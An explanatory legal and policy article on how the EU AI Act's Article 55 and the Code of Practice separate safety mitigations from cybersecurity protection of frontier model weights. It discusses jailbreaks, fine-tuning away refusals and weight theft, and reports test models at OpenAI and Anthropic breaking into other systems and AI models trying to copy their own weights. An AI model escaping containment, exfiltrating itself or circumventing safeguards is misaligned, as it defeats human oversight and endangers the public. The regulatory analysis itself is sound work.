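# Cybersecurity measures and safety mitigations for frontier AI models: where European law draws the line and what crosses it

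## Safety, security and the two routes to harm from a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The knowledge that helps a microbiologist can also help someone who wants to grow a pathogen. The European Union's AI Act uses the term systemic risk for dangers that are specific to the most capable models and can cause large-scale harm. It requires a model's provider, the company or body that develops it and places it on the market, to mitigate those risks and, separately, to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that providers may use to show compliance, has one commitment on safety mitigations and another on security mitigations.

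In ordinary English, "safety" and "security" mean nearly the same thing, and people who work on AI use them in several incompatible ways. The case for two sets of measures is easier to see in how companies build and run a model than in the words themselves.

### Where the safeguards sit

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares each prediction with the real continuation and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The resulting weights encode the model's capabilities, so anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

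Most people use the leading models through a chatbot or through software that sends requests to an application programming interface (API). The model runs on servers the provider controls, and these users never have a copy. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) calls such a model closed. Its developer can change it, limit it or take it offline, and can monitor who uses it and for what purpose. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

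Some safeguards are in the model's weights. After the main training run, the provider fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) names the two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. If the sample answers refuse requests for a nerve agent recipe, the model learns to refuse them too. This trained refusal is a tendency stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry, not a separate list of banned topics.

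Other safeguards operate outside the model. An input filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, and an output filter checks answers before they reach the user. Qi and colleagues cite OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, as examples. The provider can also keep records of use, search them for signs of abuse and close accounts.

None of these measures stops a determined person every time. Qi and colleagues report that jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent, easily get past trained refusals, and that specially constructed text can also fool the filters. Two years later, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that safeguards had improved but could still be circumvented, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The measures are still worthwhile because they reduce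 accidental harm, as Qi and colleagues point out. They recommend assessing separately how a safeguard performs with ordinary users and with attackers.

### Two routes to the same harm

Someone who wants a frontier model's help to build a biological weapon has two possible routes. The first is through the provider's interface. He can open an account and ask, and if the model refuses, he can rephrase, lie about his purpose or try a jailbreak. The second is to steal the model. He, or more plausibly a criminal group or an intelligence service, breaks into the provider's network or recruits an employee, copies the weights, a step security specialists call exfiltration, and runs the model on other hardware.

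Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocols for severe risks from its models, covers both routes by defining misuse risk as threat actors causing harm with the critical capabilities "of deployed or exfiltrated models". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* also covered both in November 2023, warning that determined people could misuse AI systems by breaking safeguards or exploiting poorly protected weights.

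The two routes differ greatly in what they require and in what the provider can do afterwards. Asking the model for harmful help takes a subscription and some patience, while stealing the model takes skill, access and then a supply of expensive hardware to run it. A provider that discovers a jailbreak can change its filters for every customer at once and ban the account. After a theft, the provider cannot change or block the stolen copy, or see what the thief asks it.

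### What survives a theft

How much protection travels with the copy depends on where each safeguard sits.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Still work, until someone fine-tunes them away |
| Gaps in knowledge, from filtering the training data | In the weights, as an absence | Remain, until someone trains the model on the missing material |
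| Input and output filters | On the provider's servers | Gone: the thief need not run any |
| Monitoring of use | On the provider's servers | Gone |
| Account bans and limits on who gets access | In the provider's customer systems | Gone |
| Updates and withdrawal of the model | In the provider's hands | No effect on the copy |

Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and more fine-tuning, on examples in which the model complies, can undo this. A stolen model would still tend to refuse those requests at first, but a thief could retrain it to comply. The evidence comes from open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one has the weights, as a thief would. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes removing refusals as needing little expertise or money, and points to thousands of variants without guardrails on Hugging Face, a site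 where developers share models. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that weights need guarding partly because whoever has them can remove most safeguards.

Filtering the training data is probably the best exception. The *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), hosted on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists this among its safety mitigations. A refusal can leave a laboratory protocol hidden in the model, where a thief could extract it. If filtering kept the protocol out of the training data, the thief would have to find it himself and train the model on it.

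Cybersecurity measures and safety mitigations cannot replace each other. Securing the weights does not stop a customer with a valid account from misusing the model, and anyone holding a stolen copy can avoid most of the protection that filters and monitoring provide.

### Three ways of telling safety from security

Few people dispute that picture, but they disagree about what to call its parts. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define "safety" and "security" inconsistently. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported agreement that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data breaches, but much looser ideas about AI safety. There are three competing ways to distinguish the two terms, and the man with an account who asks for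 weapons advice is a fair test of each.

The most intuitive way to distinguish safety from security is by whether the harm is accidental or intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number she computes from the text, which will reveal the error if noise on the line garbles the message. But an adversary who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a cryptographic code that depends on a secret key.

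On this view the would-be weapon maker is a security problem because he means harm, and Lin and colleagues do count deliberate misuse and jailbreaks as security. Yet their summary table puts a chatbot's avoidance of "inherently harmful instructions" under safety. Refusing his first question would then be a safety measure, and defending against his second, trickier attempt would be a security measure. Intent is also hard to detect, because a toxicology student and a poisoner can type the same sentence, and a filter has only that sentence to work with. Qi and colleagues concede a grey area here, since some people feed a model hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. The most important objection for the law is that stealing weights is intentional too. Both routes to harm therefore fall under security, and the distinction fails to separate the two things that a provider has to do.

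Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its environment, while security means preventing agents or conditions in the environment, often hostile ones, from harming the system. Under these definitions, the weapons request is a safety matter whatever the man intends, because the danger runs from the model to other people, and theft is a security matter.

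Khlaaf explicitly rejects defining safety as the prevention of accidents. In the engineering tradition she draws on, a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still be dangerous. The weapons case supports her view, because a model that gives a correct and helpful answer about weapons can be dangerous even though it has not malfunctioned. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly treats safety as covering unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial".

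Khlaaf disagrees with Lin and colleagues about how to classify red teaming, developers' term for deliberate attempts to get harmful output from a model. Khlaaf classes it as safety work because it explores harms that the model poses and does not measure how ready the model is to resist hostile inputs. Lin and colleagues list it among the security mechanisms, though elsewhere they want it to probe for both safety and security failures. Two companies following different papers could therefore assign the same test to different departments.

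People who agree on the direction of harm can still disagree about jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues, who define the terms almost as Khlaaf does, argue that a jailbreak matters from a security perspective even if, as critics often say, the model's bomb-making advice is too naive to worry about. The guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, and an attacker has broken it. In their view, a security failure can lead to a safety harm. That seems right as a description, but it is less helpful for deciding which rules cover the guardrail.

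Google's framework sorts measures by function, so nobody has to establish what a user intended. Security mitigations are meant to prevent the exfiltration or unauthorised modification of weights, and include access controls on the servers that hold them. Deployment mitigations are meant to counter misuse of the model while it is in service. They include trained refusals and monitoring that might detect misuse, whether the user asks politely or uses a jailbreak. The Code of Practice divides its two commitments in much the same way.

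Classifying controls by function does not settle what to call an incident, and some controls serve two functions. The same usage records, for example, might reveal both a customer who collects weapons advice and an intruder using an employee's password. For a rule about what a company must build, though, function is the most workable of the three.

Labelling a measure as a safety mitigation can lead people to test it only against accidents, and Qi and colleagues explain why that would be a mistake. Engineers can estimate accidental failures from past frequencies, but an attacker who knows how to trigger a fault can do so every time, even if chance would trigger it only once in a million uses. A refusal counts as a safety mitigation under the Code, but its tests have to assume an adversary because the person being refused may be one.

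### A vocabulary that keeps moving

The UK government's use of "safety" and "security" changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it gave its AI Safety Institute working definitions under which safety covered harms from AI, "deliberate or accidental", and security meant protecting AI systems from attackers. Using a model to make a weapon was therefore a safety problem. On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained the new name by the risks the institute would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The same misuse now counted as a security problem, though "security" here had more to do with national security and crime than with protecting computer systems. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety"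 in pivot to cybersecurity* interpreted the change as a turn to cybersecurity, which the announcement does not support.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, which ruled out a focus on bias, because the 2023 plans had included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. A ministerial statement of 24 February, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, added that risks might come "from the models themselves", which most people in the field would call a safety concern, as well as from malicious users. The mission on the AI Security Institute's page now refers to the risks of advanced AI without using the words "safety" or "security". The International AI Safety Report has kept "safety" in its title, and malicious use is the first of the three risk categories that Inside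 Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists.

Separating safety from security is harder for Chinese engineers because a single word, *anquan*, means both. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, proposes a separate term for security and gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have a safeguard for every hazard they identified. An attacker could defeat that argument by bypassing the signature check on software updates and changing how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call this simply an *anquan* problem, Zhao warns, the reviewers may ask for a longer list of hazards instead of evidence that the signature check works.

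## What the AI Act requires, and why it names cybersecurity on its own

The AI Act avoids some of this confusion through its choice of words. The four duties in the Act's *Article 55* concern "systemic risks", "serious incidents" and "cybersecurity protection", and none depends on the word "safety" or "security" alone. This helps because the law has equal force in 24 languages. French often uses *sécurité* for both safety and security, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* still lists *cybersécurité* and *sécurité* as separate subjects of the European Commission's first inquiries under the Act.

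### Which models fall under Article 55

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider places it on the market. Every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds duties for providers of a much smaller group of these models, those with systemic risk.

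A model enters this group by meeting either of two conditions, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The first is that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No single number measures capability, so the Act presumes that a model meets this condition if the computation used to train it passes a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computation its training used. Under *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the duties apply even if a company offers its model only as part of a product, such as its own chatbot.

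Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Until then, a company can be bound by the article for a recent model but not for an older one.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exclusion mattered to few people outside law firms until the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

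### The four duties

Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. As part of the evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing, or red teaming. The Act in effect treats this testing as safety work, as Khlaaf does, because Article 55 gives the purpose as "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Under Recital 114, the provider should evaluate the model particularly before first placing it on the market, and the testers may be internal or independent.

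A standard protocol still leaves much to judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and it may refuse even when evaluators are only testing what it can do. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task had it not refused. This choice is cautious, but another provider could count such refusals as failures and report its model as less dangerous.

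Point (b) requires the provider to assess the systemic risks that its model could pose in the Union, along with the sources of those risks, and to mitigate them. It covers risks from the model's development, its placing on the market and its use. This is the broadest of the four duties, and it is the main one that covers trained refusals, filters and monitoring of use. Recital 114 also mentions accountability and governance processes, monitoring after release and cooperation with the companies that build on the model.

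WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that systemic risks include what the Commission calls cyber offence, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, for example, creates a systemic risk that the provider must mitigate under point (b). Point (d) covers a separate problem, criminals breaking into the provider's own network to copy the model, and a provider can handle one of these problems well and the other badly.

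Under point (c), the provider must track and document serious incidents. It must also report relevant information about them, including possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay. Providers submit these reports through EU SEND, a secure platform the European Commission also uses for notifications of new models with systemic risk. Point (c) applies whether an incident begins with a failed safeguard or a break-in.

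Point (d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 does not define "adequate". It does not specify an attacker the protection must withstand, a technical standard, or a minimum set of controls.

Until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request) exists, a provider may use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with all four points. Under Article 55, only harmonised standards carry a presumption of compliance, so Martino Lena's description of signing the Code as creating one goes further than the text. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Trade secrets in the documents it hands over remain confidential, which matters especially for point (d), since an accurate description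 of a company's defences would help an attacker.

### What recital 115 counts as cybersecurity

Recitals do not create duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. *Recital 115*, in the European Commission's edition, gives the fullest account of point (d). It covers systemic risks and incidents first, then introduces cybersecurity with the word "Furthermore". It extends cybersecurity protection, where appropriate, across the model's entire lifecycle.

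The recital lists what the protection should take into account: accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. Because it includes accidental leakage, the list does not fit a definition of security based on hostile intent, such as Lin and colleagues'. An engineer who uploads the weights to a public folder by mistake has no hostile intent, but the result for the provider is the same as after a theft. "Circumvention of safety measures" is harder to classify, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it covers a jailbreak by an ordinary customer.

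The recital also lists four assets to secure: model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Article 55 itself mentions only the model and its physical infrastructure, so the recital suggests a broader reading in which the provider also protects the algorithms and data used to make the model. A competitor or government that obtained the training algorithms might be able to train a similar model at lower cost. Someone able to alter a training data set could change how a future model behaves without touching the weights.

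The recital suggests protection through operational security measures, cybersecurity policies, "adequate technical and established solutions", and controls on digital and physical access. Most of these would be familiar to a bank's security department. The provider should choose measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which again leaves the required level of protection open.

### Why cybersecurity is a separate duty

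Neither Article 55 nor the two recitals explain why the Act separates cybersecurity from the mitigation of systemic risks. Recital 114 simply presents them as two objectives. Some possible reasons have support in the text, and others are inferences from how providers build and run models.

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for what it then called foundation models. One point covered identifying and reducing risks. Another listed qualities that developers would have to build in, including performance, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity. The Parliament was therefore already separating cybersecurity from risk reduction, though it grouped cybersecurity with safety. The final Act dropped the list of qualities but kept cybersecurity as a separate duty. This means the separation was not a late accident, but the drafting history does not explain the reason for it.

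The best textual reason for listing cybersecurity separately is that the two duties protect different things. Point (b) protects people in the Union from a model's effects, and the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Point (d) protects the model and the buildings and machines that house it. Khlaaf draws a similar distinction based on the direction of harm.

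The text only partly supports the idea that the Act names cybersecurity separately because the adversary is different. The thief in recital 115 has no right to the model, while someone seeking weapons advice usually has an account, and some systemic risks, such as loss of control, need no human adversary at all. But this explanation doesn't fit two other entries in the recital's list well. Accidental leaks involve no adversary, and a customer can attempt to circumvent safety measures.

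We can safely infer that the duties need different expertise. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone grow a pathogen takes a biologist, while deciding who may copy a file from a server takes a security engineer, who can draw on decades of practice in other industries. The wording also suggests this, since point (a) refers to the state of the art in evaluation and recital 115 to established solutions. A regulator can insist on good access controls before the science of model evaluation matures.

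The most persuasive reason, also an inference, is that stealing a model's weights defeats most of the other safeguards at once. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but that order would not remove a copy from a criminal's server, so a rule that applies only after a theft is nearly useless.

The recitals do not support timing as a reason to list cybersecurity separately. The weights need protection before the model has any users, but Recital 114 also calls for measures against systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle.

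### Is point (d) only a special case of point (b)?

One could argue that point (d) adds little to the Act. Point (b) expressly covers sources of systemic risk, and poor protection of the weights is one such source, so a provider that complied with point (b) would have to protect its weights anyway. Recital 115 supports this view, because it describes cybersecurity protection as "related to systemic risks associated with malicious use or attacks" and ties the choice of measures to the risks involved. On this reading, point (d) is a reminder, added because cybersecurity is easy to overlook in a discussion about bioweapons and rogue models.

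The sceptic is largely right about the purpose. European law would have little reason to impose a special duty to protect model weights if their theft harmed only the provider's finances. But the two points impose different legal obligations. Point (b) calls for a judgement about overall risk, which allows trade-offs. A provider might argue that its filters are excellent and theft is unlikely, so the remaining risk is low. Under point (d), the provider must adequately protect the model and its infrastructure, however good its filters are.

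If a rival company steals the weights to avoid the cost of training, and then runs the model behind filters as strict as the original ones, the risk to the public hardly changes. The AI Office would struggle to show a failure under point (b), but it could still find under point (d) that the original provider had protected its model inadequately. The wording of point (d) does not limit this duty to protection against systemic risks. Only recital 115 does, and the sceptic can rely on it to argue that a purely commercial theft falls outside the duty.

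So although point (d) overlaps heavily with point (b) in purpose, it also sets a minimum level of cybersecurity that a provider must meet, however strong its other measures are.

### Article 15 and California's SB 53

Elsewhere in the Act, "cybersecurity" has a wider meaning. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Its paragraph on cybersecurity covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's outputs or performance, including data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make the model produce errors).

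A job applicant might hide a line in his CV that no human reader will notice but that makes the screening software rank him first. Under Article 15, a defence against this trick is a cybersecurity measure. The case of a chatbot user who words a request just as cunningly to get weapons advice falls mainly under points (a) and (b) of Article 55, though the mention of circumvention in recital 115 leaves some doubt.

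The difference makes some sense. The applicant corrupts a decision the employer relies on, so the system's owner is a victim, whereas the chatbot user gets what he wants from the system and the potential victims are strangers. But a company that builds its hiring software on someone else's frontier model will meet both meanings of cybersecurity in one product. It has to defend the hiring system against doctored CVs as part of cybersecurity, while the model's provider must secure the weights as part of cybersecurity but will probably classify its work on hostile inputs under systemic risk. A contract that assigns "cybersecurity" to one side without defining it could leave it unclear who is responsible for what.

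California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is closer to Article 55. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. In it, they must describe how they approach mitigations for catastrophic risks, based on their assessments of what the model can do. They must separately describe how they approach cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

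Two legislatures listed the protection of weights separately. This is modest evidence that the separation reflects something about the technology and not just the EU's drafting, although both could have borrowed it from the companies, whose own frameworks often make the same distinction. The California item is narrower because it covers weights but not servers or buildings. It is also limited to "unreleased" weights, whereas Article 55 leaves open what a developer must still secure after publishing them. SB 53 is also weaker because it requires the developer to describe its practices and follow them, but the item sets no level of protection comparable to the Act's "adequate".

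### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 applied for a year before any regulator could punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to investigate and fine providers, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Article 93 covers corrective measures, which in serious cases can include restricting the model's availability in the Union.

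Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine providers for ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

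These powers suit points (a) and (b) better than point (d). The AI Office can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but to find out who can enter the server room it depends mostly on documents. According to Mondaq's summary, the power to inspect premises applies to AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model, and is not among the powers over models themselves. A provider that also sells a chatbot may therefore be open to inspection through the rules on AI systems.

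The AI Office sent its first requests for information under Article 91 in late August 2026, but accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and is probably the more reliable source. The later date falls on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

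According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content, and concerned transparency and copyright. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name, and covered the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks, evaluation by independent outsiders, and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Press reports of letters to "more than 30 companies", such as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), can give the mistaken impression that the Commission questioned all of them about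 security.

It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers incorrectly. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows fines for not answering at all, so the title may not protect a provider that doesn't respond.

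OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny in the autumn. Both had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Constantin had not independently verified the Euronews account.

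The European Commission later confirmed the main point on 25 November 2026, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the Union was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices. The Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, contributed questions to the requests. The statement mentions no finding of infringement and no fine.

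Whether the Act covers these incidents is still disputed, because the models were being tested. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both positions.

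The text partly supports both sides. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market, which favours the lawmakers. But point (b) covers risks that stem from a model's development, and recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Those words would have little effect if the duties began only at release. The Commission's reading seems stronger for a model that is already on the market or is later released, but it is much harder to defend for one that is never released.

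The AI Office also has limited means to enforce the rules. It had about 125 staff in October 2026, and Benifei doubts that this is nearly enough. The Brussels Times reported in July that a planned European capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity should be operational in 2027. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

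## How the Code of Practice separates safety mitigations from security mitigations

Article 55 does not define "adequate" cybersecurity and gives little detail on how a provider should mitigate systemic risks. The Code of Practice provides much of this detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 28 organisations had signed the whole Code by April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list. A provider that has signed is called a Signatory.

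*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Most concern how a company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reports to the AI Office. Commitments 5 and 6 cover the measures that reduce the risk. Both cite Article 55(1) and recital 114 as their legal basis, but only Commitment 6 cites recital 115, which explains the cybersecurity duty.

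### Commitment 5: limiting what the model does

Commitment 5 contains a single measure, which requires the Signatory to choose safety mitigations that make the systemic risks it has identified acceptable. One example of such a risk is that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The mitigations must fit the way the Signatory distributes the model, because a filter on its server has no effect on a model that people run on their own machines. They must also be robust enough against people who try to defeat them by jailbreaking or fine-tuning the model.

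The mitigations must be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. The glossary places the state of the art above best practice, which is what providers of such models generally accept as best, so a Signatory that copies its competitors' filters may fall short.

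Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of safety mitigations. A Signatory can filter the training data, check the model's inputs and outputs, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It can open access in stages, starting with vetted users. It can offer tools that help other people reduce the risk, or use techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour. The last examples address newer problems, such as how AI agents should identify themselves to each other and how to stop a model from subverting its own safeguards.

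None of the eight examples is compulsory. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which listed six examples, explained that the field had few solutions known to work and that a fixed list could become outdated or even counterproductive.

Staged access can include not publishing the model's weights at first. Deciding whether to release the weights therefore falls under Commitment 5, on safety, while protecting them from theft falls under Commitment 6, on security.

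### Commitment 6: protecting the model itself

Commitment 6 repeats the duty in Article 55(1)(d) to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, and adds that the purpose is to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level. The Signatory first defines a Security Goal, which states which attackers its security mitigations must withstand. It then implements mitigations that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the chapter.

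Appendix 4 pairs each of its 25 objectives with at least one measure. One objective is to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the measure is a secure internal register of all the devices and locations that hold one. Another is to prevent the weights from being copied to devices the company does not manage, through access controls and automatic alerts. The rest cover ordinary network security, the software through which people and programs use the weights, insider threats, and ways of checking that the protection works.

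A Signatory may replace a listed measure if it achieves the same objective in another way. For example, a company that keeps its model weights on machines with no outside connection might argue that it does not need the alerts, but it would have to justify this in its report to the AI Office. Signatories may also phase in the measures as their models become more capable.

Given its stated purpose, Commitment 6 seems not to cover purely commercial theft, which gives some support to the view that point (d) of Article 55 is only a special case of point (b). But adhering to the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could still argue that point (d) requires more.

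| | Commitment 5: safety mitigations | Commitment 6: security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the systemic risks from the model acceptable | Keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable |
| Threat | Any source of systemic risk, including customers' misuse and the model's own behaviour | The attackers in the Security Goal, including insiders, and accidental leaks |
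| Form of the duty | Eight examples, none compulsory | 25 required objectives, with measures the Signatory can replace |
| Test of adequacy | Appropriate, and robust enough against attempts to defeat them | Sufficient to meet the Security Goal |
| Duration | The whole lifecycle | The whole lifecycle, until the provider publishes or securely deletes the weights |
| Exemption | None | A model less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download |
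| Evidence | Model evaluations, including under attack (Appendix 3.3) | Security reviews, attempted break-ins, staff integrity tests and intrusion detection (Appendix 4.5) |
| Report to the AI Office | All mitigations, how they meet the requirements, and their limitations (Measure 7.3, point 2) | The Security Goal, all mitigations, how they meet the goal, and reasons for replacing any listed measure (Measure 7.3, point 3) |

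Evaluators test a safety mitigation, such as a model's refusals, by attacking the model, and they test a security mitigation, such as access controls, by attacking the company. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider's case for release depends on a particular safety mitigation, the more thoroughly the provider must test that mitigation. If the case depends on one filter, the provider has to examine whether the filter works as planned, whether people have got past it, and how likely it is to become less effective. Under Appendix 4.5, red teams try to get into the company's network and buildings, and bug bounties reward outsiders who report flaws.

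The Code guarantees outsiders a smaller role in security than in safety. Independent evaluators must normally test the model, with limited exceptions, but a company needs an independent security review only if its internal expertise is inadequate. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had required frequent reviews by an accredited third party. The final rule is a weak point in the Code because a company that lacks security expertise is badly placed to judge whether it needs a review.

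In its report to the AI Office, a Signatory must describe the limitations of its safety mitigations, but it does not have to list known gaps in its security. Secrecy is not a very good reason for this difference, because the AI Office receives the report in confidence, normally without redactions, and the Signatory can remove sensitive details from the summary it publishes.

### The Security Goal and RAND's five levels

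A Signatory's Security Goal must cover non-state external threats, insider threats and any other attackers the Signatory expects. It must also take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the Signatory's models.

The glossary defines non-state external threats as operations comparable to the work of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target organisation. Insider threats include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies, accidental leaks, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of secure storage.

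The description of the outside attackers comes almost word for word from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND grouped attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each. For example, a system reaches Security Level 3 (SL3) if it can probably stop attackers of the third class.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Time | Budget for the operation |
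|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

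To work out what each level requires, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to attack, and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security. The experts gave the most capable SL3 attackers a better than 80% chance of success at social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and a 60–80% chance at bribery. They gave a lone professional at SL2 at most a 20% chance at bribery. Success here means a useful step towards the weights, which may still be far from a complete theft.

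These figures are rounded expert opinion, not measured rates. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states, whose best operations rarely become public. RAND warns that the assessments may underestimate the threat because of this secrecy.

The Code assumes the same attacker as RAND but does not include all of RAND's defences. Appendix 4 omits four measures that RAND lists for SL3: two independent layers of security, decoy systems that reveal intruders, approval by several people for sensitive access, and control of suppliers' security. It does include confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model is running. RAND does not recommend this below SL4, though the Code requires it only "as appropriate".

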